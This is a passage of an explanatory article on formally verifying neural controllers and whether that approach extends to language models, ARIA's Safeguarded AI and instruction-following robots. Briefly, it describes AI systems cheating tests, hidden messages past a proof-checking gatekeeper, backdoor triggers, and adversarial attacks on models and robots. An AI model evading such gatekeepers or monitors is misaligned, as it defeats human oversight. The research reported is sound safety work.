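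The excess tends to accumulate. Suppose the braking car starts with a gap of 29 to 31 m and a speed of 19 to 21 m/s, and the network makes a decision every half second. After one step, the possible states form a slanted parallelogram, because a faster start leaves the car closer to the obstacle. A tool that stores only a range for the gap and a range for the speed has to draw a rectangle around the parallelogram and carry the whole rectangle into the next step. After two steps, the rectangle has 3.4 times the area of the true set, even if the tool doesn't approximate the network. Engineers call this wrapping error. If the error keeps growing, the rectangle eventually includes crash states that the car can't reach, and the tool returns "unknown".

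Dividing the starting set into smaller pieces reduces the error, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does with the number of a network's inputs. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) attributes the poor scaling of precise methods to this growth, and combines the usual forward calculation with one that runs backwards in time.

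An annual competition compares the tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe 12 benchmarks and four participants. One of these, CORA, represents sets by curved shapes that fit better than boxes. Some of its results:

| System | State variables | Duration | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Verified | 3 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | Verified | 412 s |
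| The same, trained for robustness | 4 | 6 s | Verified | 2 s |
| Drone rising to a set height | 12 | 5 s | Verified | 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unknown | 95 s |

The difficulty of verification evidently depends on more than the number of variables. The drone has three times as many variables as the spacecraft, but the spacecraft's starting region is far larger (its positions alone cover a square 36 m wide), and its guarantee has to last eight times as long. Simulations of the docking looked stable, but the computed set "explodes over time". The two robot controllers show again that training can make verification much easier.

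In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) adapt the branch-and-bound search of open-loop verifiers to this problem. Their program, CLIPPER, treats all the time steps as one long network, in which copies of the controller alternate with linear bounds on the physics. It can split a unit of the controller or the range of a physical quantity at any step, whichever seems likely to tighten the result more. On 12 problems from the 2025 competition, CLIPPER certified six of the eight whose requirements hold and computed reachable sets for all four whose requirements fail. CORA had the next-highest total, eight of the 12.

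CLIPPER certified cruise control over 50 steps in half a second, while CORA took a minute. CLIPPER was slower on systems that turn, such as the robot, because it stores sets as boxes, which fit a rotating set badly. None of the six tools could settle the drone or the docking problem. This is consistent with CORA's success with the drone in 2026, because the competition used continuous motion, while Akinwande and colleagues tested the tools in discrete time, where the state jumps from one step to the next. A discrete-time proof also doesn't cover the motion between steps, and a car at 20 m/s moves 2 m in a tenth of a second.

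These guarantees cover short durations and small sets of starting states. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s, the vehicle ahead slows in one prescribed way, and the guarantee ends after 5 s. That can be enough for an emergency stop, because the car is stationary by then, but not for a motorway trip. Teuber and colleagues tried four reachability tools, each with several settings, on their own cruise-control problem. The only tool to prove anything needed 711 seconds to guarantee safety for 0.1 s from 0.009% of the states. VerSAILLE took 124 seconds to guarantee safety for unlimited time from all of them. But this comparison favours VerSAILLE, because the tools had to derive information that its proved envelope already contained. Most machines don't come with such an envelope.

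### Learned certificates

An invariant also gives a guarantee without a time limit, and a computer can look for one. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that separates all the states the system can reach from all the unsafe ones. For the car, a natural candidate is

h(d, v) = d − v²/16

It is zero or more in the safe states and negative in any collision at speed. Its rate of change follows from d′ = −v and v′ = −b:

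h′ = −v + vb/8 = v(b/8 − 1)

With b = 8 this is zero, so full braking keeps h constant. With less braking h falls, which is safe while h is well above zero but takes the car out of the safe set once h reaches zero. The function h is a certificate for any controller that brakes fully in time. No certificate can exist for the braking network if the car starts at 30 m and 20 m/s, because it then crashes.

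A Lyapunov function is positive everywhere except at a target state and decreases along every path, as a pendulum's energy does under friction, so finding one proves that the system settles at the target. A drone's controller needs this property to hover, but the drone could still hit something on its way to the target, so the engineers also need a barrier.

For a car on a straight road, h can be derived from school physics. For more complicated machines, researchers train a second network to be the certificate. Usually they alternate between training it and using a verifier to check whether it meets the conditions everywhere, adding each counterexample to the training data. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) combine training and verification. They train on whole sets of states and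 define the training error so that it bounds every violation of the conditions, which means the certificate is proved once the error reaches zero. They report that the method scales well with the number of state variables. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) likewise claims that its advantage over earlier verifiers is largest for systems with many variables.

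Progress on certificates is harder to judge than progress on reachability, because there are fewer shared points of comparison. In the 2025 contest for network verifiers, the certificate problems had between two and six inputs. Teuber and colleagues wrote in 2024 that verified certificates for neural controllers in continuous time had not gone beyond linear controllers with a single layer. A learned certificate is also as opaque as the controller. An engineer can see why d − v²/16 works and can tell from the 16 that it assumes good brakes, but can't read such assumptions from a certificate made of a thousand weights, even though it proves the same kind of fact.

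The methods differ in what they need and what they guarantee:

| Method | What people must supply | Duration | Size of the examples above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope (VerSAILLE) | A model and a proved envelope | Unlimited | Two or three varying quantities, up to 270 units |
| Reachability | A model and a set of starting states | Usually seconds | Up to 12 state variables |
| Learned certificate | A model | Unlimited | Two to six inputs |

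### The model and the road

All three need a model of the physical system, and the proof covers only that model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), which presents the logic behind VerSAILLE, states that safety carries over to the real machine only as far as the model is adequate.

In the braking example, small departures have large effects. Take a controller that follows the corrected constraint exactly and starts to brake fully at the last safe moment, 25 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. In the model it stops just in time. On the road:

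| What differs from the model | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| The sensor reports 25 m when the gap is 23 m | 5.7 m/s |
| The brakes respond 0.2 s late | 8 m/s |
| Worn brakes or a wet road allow only 6 m/s² | 10 m/s |

The last is worse than the 7.0 m/s of the original crash. Proving a controller safe can encourage engineers to use the whole margin that the model allows, which leaves none to absorb errors in the model.

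People are even harder to model than brakes. The competition's benchmarks include a version of the aircraft adviser in which the pilot can choose how sharply to follow the advice. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 ft/s, CORA proved there is no near collision if the pilot always picks the middle option, and found a violation if the pilot always picks the worst. The network is the same in both cases, so no constraint on it could establish whether the aircraft is safe.

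Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, found a mismatch between the written specification of a public challenge and the simulator. They had proved an envelope for motorway driving from the specification, in which the action "brake" always slows the car. In the simulator, "brake" instead lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. If the car was doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" set the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerated. Even a correct proof that a network trained in that simulator always chooses "brake" near another car would therefore not show that the car is safe. After changing the simulator's settings, they trained a new network and found 538 cases in which it crashed although braking could have prevented the crash.

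### Allowing for error in the proof

The usual reply is to put the errors into the model. Instead of assuming exact values, engineers assume ranges, and the proof covers the worst combination. If the gap reading can be wrong by 2 m, the brakes can respond up to 0.2 s late and their full force can be as low as 6 m/s², the safe states become

d ≥ 2 + 0.2v + v²/12

At 20 m/s this requires 39.3 m instead of 25 m. Each allowance makes the car more cautious, and with enough of them it may be too slow or too cautious to use. The proof is just as certain, but it is now about a car that may have bad brakes, a slow response and a faulty sensor all at once.

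Prebet and colleagues take this approach. In their model, the controller may react at any time up to T, and the available braking may vary between two bounds during the drive. The car in front may accelerate or brake at any rate within its physical limits at any moment, including braking fully just after the controller decides. They require, much as the RSS rule does, that a car's length remain between the cars if both brake to a stop. The result holds for any trip length, even if the driver in front is malicious.

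The proof holds only for a single lane. It excludes states in which no action could prevent a crash, but a car that cuts in from the next lane can put the controller in such a state. The network in this study also received the positions of up to three further cars, and the researchers assumed that each of these was slower than the one ahead of it. That assumption regularly fails in traffic jams.

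Engineers still have to set the ranges by measurement. Nobody can prove that a brake will never deliver less than 6 m/s² of deceleration, so engineers test brakes on wet roads and choose a bound with some margin. The safety argument, which was supposed to replace testing, therefore still depends on it. But testing works better here than it does for a network, because friction and delay are single quantities that vary in understood ways, and engineers have measured them for a century.

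### Checking the model while driving

The other reply is to check the assumptions while the system runs. ModelPlex can generate two kinds of monitor from a proved model. A controller monitor sits between the network and the brakes, checks whether each decision is within the envelope, and substitutes a safe fallback, such as full braking, if it isn't. A model monitor checks whether the measured motion is consistent with the model, for example whether the car slowed by at least 4 m/s after half a second of full braking.

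*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) points out that the monitor can discard a bad decision before it has any effect, but can detect a violation of the model only through its physical consequences. If the car on the wet road brakes at the last moment, the model monitor will detect within half a second that it is slowing too little. By then the fallback, full braking, is useless because the brakes are already at their limit. A model monitor helps if the departure from the model shows up early, while there is distance to spare, so engineers still need margins. The monitor also relies on sensors, and could miss a consistent 2 m error in the measured gap, since the gap would still shrink at the right rate.

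Monitors can also be too strict. Prebet and colleagues planned to use a shield, a monitor that picks the network's highest-ranked action among those the envelope allows. The shield intervenes only while the world matches the model, and the simulator departed from the model so often that the shield would have been inactive in most situations. They therefore kept only the most safety-critical part of the check, whether the proof covers the current state. This kept the shield working, but the check no longer tested whether the other cars moved as the model assumed.

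A shield makes the car as safe as the envelope without any proof about the network, so the network can be any size and need not satisfy any constraint by itself. Describing the network may therefore be unnecessary for safety alone. Prebet and colleagues give several reasons to verify it anyway. Some machines have no safe fallback; an aircraft, for example, can't simply stop. When the range of actions is continuous, a shield can't try each one. Attempting a proof also shows engineers before deployment where and how often the network would have chosen wrongly, whereas a shield would reveal this only by overruling the network on the road.

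## Whether the approach reaches language and other non-physical tasks

A braking controller has physical quantities as its inputs and outputs, and a program can check whether they satisfy a rule. Most control problems have both features, so we can't tell from them which one makes the approach work. Some tasks outside physics have only the checkable rule. For example, simple arithmetic was enough to prove that Bollig's network for scoring job applicants violates its constraint.

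### Loans and fairness

Suppose a lender trains a network f to score applicants from their income, debts and other details. The lender wants to be sure that a higher income never counts against anyone:

for all x and x′ in X, if x′ has a higher income than x and the two are otherwise identical, then f(x′) ≥ f(x)

This is a monotonicity constraint, like "braking never decreases as the gap closes". It compares the network's outputs for two inputs, and the lender can prove that the network satisfies it or build it into the network in the same ways.

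Some fairness requirements have the same form. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, distinguish individual fairness, which requires similar decisions for similar people, from group fairness, which requires the people who get each decision to have the same demographic make-up as the population. A simple version of individual fairness is:

for all x and x′ in X, if x and x′ differ only in ethnicity, then the lender makes the same decision for both

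A network can satisfy this and still treat ethnic groups very differently. Suppose the lender approves anyone for whom

i + 0.5p ≥ 50

where i is the applicant's income and p is the average income in the neighbourhood, both in thousands of pounds. Ethnicity doesn't appear in the formula, so the constraint is true. But if most members of one group live where p is 40 and most members of another where p is 24, the first group typically needs an income of £30,000 and the second £38,000. The lender could tighten the constraint to cover applicants who differ in ethnicity and neighbourhood, and a verifier would then find a counterexample. Whether a neighbourhood is legitimate evidence about a borrower is a question for people and the law.

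Group fairness is a property of a population, so proving it requires a description of who applies. It can also conflict with individual fairness. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another earn at least £30,000, and the lender approves exactly those people. To approve half of each group instead, the lender has to set different income thresholds for the two groups, and then some applicants who differ only in ethnicity get different decisions. Both requirements are precise enough to prove, but a proof can't show which one the lender ought to adopt.

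A lender that rejects everyone satisfies all of these constraints, just as a car that never moves satisfies a rule against collisions. An inadequate specification is easier to notice in physical tasks, because a crash makes the problem obvious, while an unfair loan refusal may look just like a fair one.

### Programs and proofs

Computer programs also have formal criteria. For a program that sorts lists, the specification could be:

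for every list a, the output is in ascending order and contains the same items as a, each the same number of times

Without the second half, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. The full version still doesn't cover how long the program takes or whether the user wanted a sorted list.

A language model can write such a program together with a proof that it meets the specification. A proof assistant, which is software that checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, then accepts or rejects the proof, so the user doesn't have to trust or understand the model. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, citing Ars Technica, Google DeepMind's AI agents spent four weeks on a project in which they proved several cryptographic guarantees of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. The agents also correctly found that old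 versions with known faults could not be verified. The proofs covered parts of the protocol, not the whole app, and people reviewed the work at key stages.

Mathematics works the same way, with a theorem as x and a proof as y. The weak point is translating the original question into formal language. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a hard theorem into a trivial or false statement.

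However, each of these proofs covers only one output. The model may write ten bad proofs before a good one, and the proof assistant rejects the bad ones. For the braking network, engineers wanted to prove that every output would be acceptable, because a car can't wait for a second attempt. Checking outputs one at a time works for a model of any size, just as a shield works for a controller of any size, but it reveals almost nothing about the model. A valid proof of one theorem doesn't show how the model found it or whether it will prove the next one.

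In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, MIT physicist Max Tegmark gives an example that comes closer to describing the network. Researchers used an automated tool to extract Python code from a network that had learned to add, then proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The proof applies to the extracted code, so it describes the network only if somebody also shows that the code and the network always give the same output. Users who run the code instead of the network don't need that step.

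Constraints can work for a non-physical task only if it has a criterion that people accept and a program can evaluate. Physical quantities also help because a few numbers can describe the situation, so the network can be small and one proof can cover a range of inputs.

### Why a good reply has no formula

Developers usually want a chatbot's replies to be helpful, true and harmless. Sifakis excluded conversation from formal treatment because nobody has written an agreed input-output constraint P(x, y) for such qualities.

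The quality of a reply depends on facts outside the text. Stating the dangerous dose of paracetamol helps a nurse who asks for it, but could be disastrous if a person in despair asks the same question in the same words. The question x and the reply y are identical in both cases, so no predicate on (x, y) can approve one and reject the other. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, records the participants' agreement that safety depends on context in this way. Truth can also depend on context, since "the pharmacy is open" can be true at noon and false at midnight. Adding the time to x solves that case, but nobody can list everything that might matter.

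People also disagree about which replies are good. In 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the people it paid to compare replies agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A majority vote would settle each comparison, but it wouldn't provide a rule for judging replies to new questions.

Small changes in wording can also change the meaning completely. "Safe for adults" and "safe for infants" differ by one word, but a reply that is correct for one may be dangerous for the other. By contrast, a car needs almost the same braking at a gap of 12.1 m as at 12 m, and a constraint can rely on this.

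In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, the philosopher Rémy Demichelis (2024) thinks the problem lies in language itself. He draws on Wittgenstein's view that people learn words through use, without a rule that determines every application. He also retells an ancient joke in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes brings him a plucked rooster. Demichelis concludes that complete explicability of algorithms is a vain hope, because deep-learning systems attach labels to things much as people do.

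His argument explains well why nobody can define "harmless" once and for all, but it proves less about networks in general. The words "gap" and "braking" also get their meaning from use, yet engineers have agreed on how to measure both, which is enough for a proof. A rule can also be useful without capturing the whole meaning of a word.

Conversation even allows some exact constraints, such as

- the reply has at most 100 words
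- the reply contains no run of 16 digits

A program can enforce both constraints on any chatbot. The second stops the chatbot from printing a credit card number in digits, although it could still spell the number out in words. Prescribed constraints on a controller also leave most of its behaviour open. For a car, engineers found an envelope that rules out every collision in the model, but nobody has found constraints on text that rule out every harmful reply.

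### What researchers have proved about language models

The best-developed proofs about language concern word substitutions. Suppose a classifier gives each word in a film review a score, adds the scores, and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. In "a good film with a strong cast", "good" scores 2, "strong" scores 1.5, and the other words score 0. A researcher allows "fine" (1) or "decent" (0.8) in place of "good", and "solid" (1.2) in place of "strong". The lowest possible total is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, so the review is still labeled positive under every allowed substitution.

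A real film review may have 50 replaceable words. With five options for each, there are about 10³⁵ versions, far too many to test, but interval bounds can cover them all at once. In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues trained networks with such bounds to classify reviews. The best classified about 75% of reviews correctly even when an attacker chose the substitutions, compared with 8% after ordinary training. These networks were small and used older designs than the transformer. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues extended similar methods to transformers in 2020, but with at most three layers, while large language models have dozens.

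Transformers are harder to bound partly because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. If x lies between 1 and 3, then so does 4 − x, and interval bounds place their product between 1 and 9, although x(4 − x) actually stays between 3 and 4. Errors like this accumulate across layers. A chatbot also writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and adds each token to its next input, so a proof about a long reply would have to chain hundreds of runs of the network, as a closed-loop proof chains runs of a controller.

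Language models are also harder to verify because of their size. According to Dolcetti and colleagues, networks in the annual verification contest have a few hundred to a few million parameters, while language models have hundreds of billions. The contest has also included an image network with 138 million parameters, which is still over a thousand times smaller. The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* concludes that strong bounds for large language models are difficult to achieve in practice.

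Even a successful proof would show only that a label doesn't change when somebody swaps words from a fixed list, whereas users want replies to stay true and harmless however they phrase a question. Sometimes changing a word should change the output. A chatbot that gave the same answer to "Is this plant safe for cats?" and "Is this plant safe for dogs?" would count as robust, even though the answer might be wrong for one of the animals.

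Another approach is to define exactly what it means for a model to follow rules. Xue (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, uses a logic of if-then rules. One example starts from the facts A and D and these rules:

- if A, then B
- if A, then C
- if D, then E
- if C and E, then F

A correct reasoner first adds B, C and E, and then F. It must never drop a known fact, skip a rule that applies, or add anything that the rules don't support. An attacker can therefore try to make the model violate any of these three requirements.

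Xue worked out attacks on a theoretical transformer and tried them on small trained ones. The attacks that made the model forget a fact or skip a rule often succeeded, but the theoretical attack meant to force an arbitrary conclusion failed. Xue also tested larger models. In one experiment, GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, had learned recipes from a game, including "If I have Wool, then I can create String". After an attacker added gibberish to the prompt, the model left out string and the fishing rod that requires it. In Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3, successful attacks reduced the attention to the suppressed rule, as the theory predicts.

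This provides a precise P for rule-following, but the evidence about the large models comes from experiments, not proofs. This P also applies only to rules written in logical form. "Never help anyone build a weapon" can't be written that way until somebody defines what counts as help, which raises the problem of defining "harmless" again.

### Specifying effects instead of outputs

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose specifying what an output does to the world. They argue that testing can't provide adequate assurance for powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, for example, and users got round its safety measures within a day. Their alternative has three components:

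- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model

Without a world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, people can only verify relations between inputs and outputs. With one, they can verify relations between inputs and outcomes. A simplified requirement might be

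for every W in M and every x in X, the probability of harm after output f(x) is at most ε

where M is a set of possible world models. Using several covers uncertainty that nobody can express as a single probability. The braking proofs from control envelopes are a simple case. There the world model consists of the equations of motion, M could include every braking limit from 6 to 8 m/s², harm means a collision, and ε is zero.

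The framework also allows guarantees weaker than absolute proof, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that bound that becomes more accurate with more computation. But the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "cause" are hard to formalise in general.

A chatbot's relevant effects happen mostly through people, so a world model would have to predict whether somebody believes a false claim or acts on bad medical advice. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that the model must therefore include the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one. He thinks engineers should build it with symbolic methods so that they can prove properties of it. This would restore the missing context to P, but it would first require a reliable mathematical account of how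 people respond to language, and developing one may be harder than writing P directly.

### The British research programme

The largest effort to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and originally aimed to show that powerful AI could work in demanding settings behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against a specification. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) announced two of the programme's nine application projects. One was to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid, and the other was to check AI systems that analyse business processes, a non-physical task with models that can be analysed mathematically.

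That November, ARIA cancelled its plan to spend £18 million on developing specialised AI models and extended its mathematical tools beyond the control of physical systems to software, hardware and other areas. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so there was less reason to develop specialised ones. In his view, one advantage of proofs is that an AI system finds it harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

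Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, its revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, and later ones may include energy, transport and medical devices. It is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page invites teams to use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will then attack the software.

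This moves the programme towards a field where precise specifications are relatively easy to write, but ARIA's stated reasons are different. Dalrymple mentions faster feedback and the need to protect infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks, and Ammann presents physical systems as a later stage. She also expects that as machines write more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

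### The sceptics and the replies

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. Even if they did, he argues, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to derive strong guarantees about AI systems in the real world.

Ammann answers him and others in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A model doesn't have to be exact, she says, as long as the true behaviour lies within its bounds. Engineers can prove that a car stops in time without modelling the chemistry of its tyres if the brakes always deliver a deceleration of at least 6 m/s². This is a good answer where people can measure such bounds and have a reasonable margin. If the bounds are very wide, the system may have to refuse almost everything.

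Biology is a harder test. Ammann suggests checking every protein in a virus against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus enter, it can't infect anyone. She admits that this check would also rule out some helpful gene therapies and is beyond current capabilities. Zac Hatfield-Dodds is far more pessimistic. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says proposals of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

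Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, defends a more modest version in a comment on Ammann's post. A machine that makes DNA could be restricted to sequences on a list approved by a safety board. A program can check the list without any knowledge of biology, because the board makes the difficult judgement in advance. This resembles Sifakis's finite list of approved replies, which would be too limited for conversation, but people are much more likely to accept it because a laboratory can work with a limited set of sequences.

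Omohundro also concedes that proving properties of transformers from their weights is unlikely to be practical. He wants the AI system to supply a proof with each solution, so that a gatekeeper can check the proof and block anything that fails. Ammann adds a safeguard against hidden messages. If the gatekeeper accepts only a solution that is provably correct and unique, the system can only give that solution or refuse, so it conveys at most one bit of information. Most questions in a conversation have many good answers, so this protection is poorly suited to chatbots.

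Another commenter complains that supporters discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of current and near-future AI when arguing that they are necessary. The complaint seems partly fair, because Ammann says the approach is meant for systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology, yet she says formally specifying safety for chatbots seems intractable. Her position is consistent if people stop talking to such systems and accept only checked solutions from them. A third commenter asks how much economically valuable work the systems could still do under that restriction, and nobody in the discussion gives a figure.

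The first of these critics also called the agenda "vaporware" in early 2025. Omohundro replied by pointing to rapid progress in automated theorem proving, and the Signal project supports his point for software. But Hatfield-Dodds already welcomed verified software. He denied that it was a substitute for work on AI safety, and the proofs about Signal aren't relevant to that disagreement.

### Robots that take instructions

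Some robots now combine physical control with open-ended language. A vision-language-action model is a large network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. For example, someone might tell a robot arm, "Put the tea where my grandmother can reach it."

Engineers can limit the arm's speed without analysing the network at all. If u is the velocity that the network chooses, in m/s, the robot instead uses

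u′ = u × min(1, 0.25/|u|)

when u isn't zero, and stays still when it is. The commanded speed never exceeds 0.25 m/s, however large the network is. Engineers can limit the steady force in a similar way, by capping the current to the motors. These limits hold even if an attacker has tampered with the training data so that a secret signal triggers harmful behaviour, a danger that the Pennsylvania workshop discussed.

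A rule about nearby people needs a model of motion. Suppose the arm moves at 1 m/s towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The arm takes 0.1 s to react and then slows at 5 m/s², so it travels 0.2 m before it stops, while the person covers 0.48 m. The arm must begin to react when they are at least 0.68 m apart. If the arm moves at 0.25 m/s, about 0.27 m is enough. Both figures depend on the camera software measuring the distance correctly, so the proof needs a perception contract.

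Limits on speed and force don't show whether the robot has followed the instruction. A robot that never moves obeys all of them, and one that moves slowly and gently can still hand a child a bottle of bleach. Engineers could also require that the cup end up upright, within 0.6 m of the grandmother's hand and at least 5 cm from the edge of the table. A program can check all three conditions if it has the positions. But the robot also has to identify the right person and tell whether she is awake, and the next instruction will need different conditions.

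Researchers have tried to automate the translation of words into formal conditions. In 2025, Zachary Ravichandran and colleagues described RoboGuard, in which a language model turns general safety rules into temporal logic formulas that suit the robot's surroundings. A conventional algorithm then changes the robot's plan to satisfy the formulas. In tests where attackers tried to make robots do dangerous things, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92% to under 2.5%. The algorithm can guarantee that the plan satisfies the formulas, but nobody has proved that the formulas express what the rules mean.

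Software agents raise the same issue. A program can ensure that an agent never transfers more than £100 from a bank account, but it can't ensure that the transfer is the one the user intended. With robots, the harm an action does depends on more than its physical properties. Participants in the Pennsylvania workshop gave the example of a robot that spills water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care. The arm's speed and force and the amount of water could be the same in both places.
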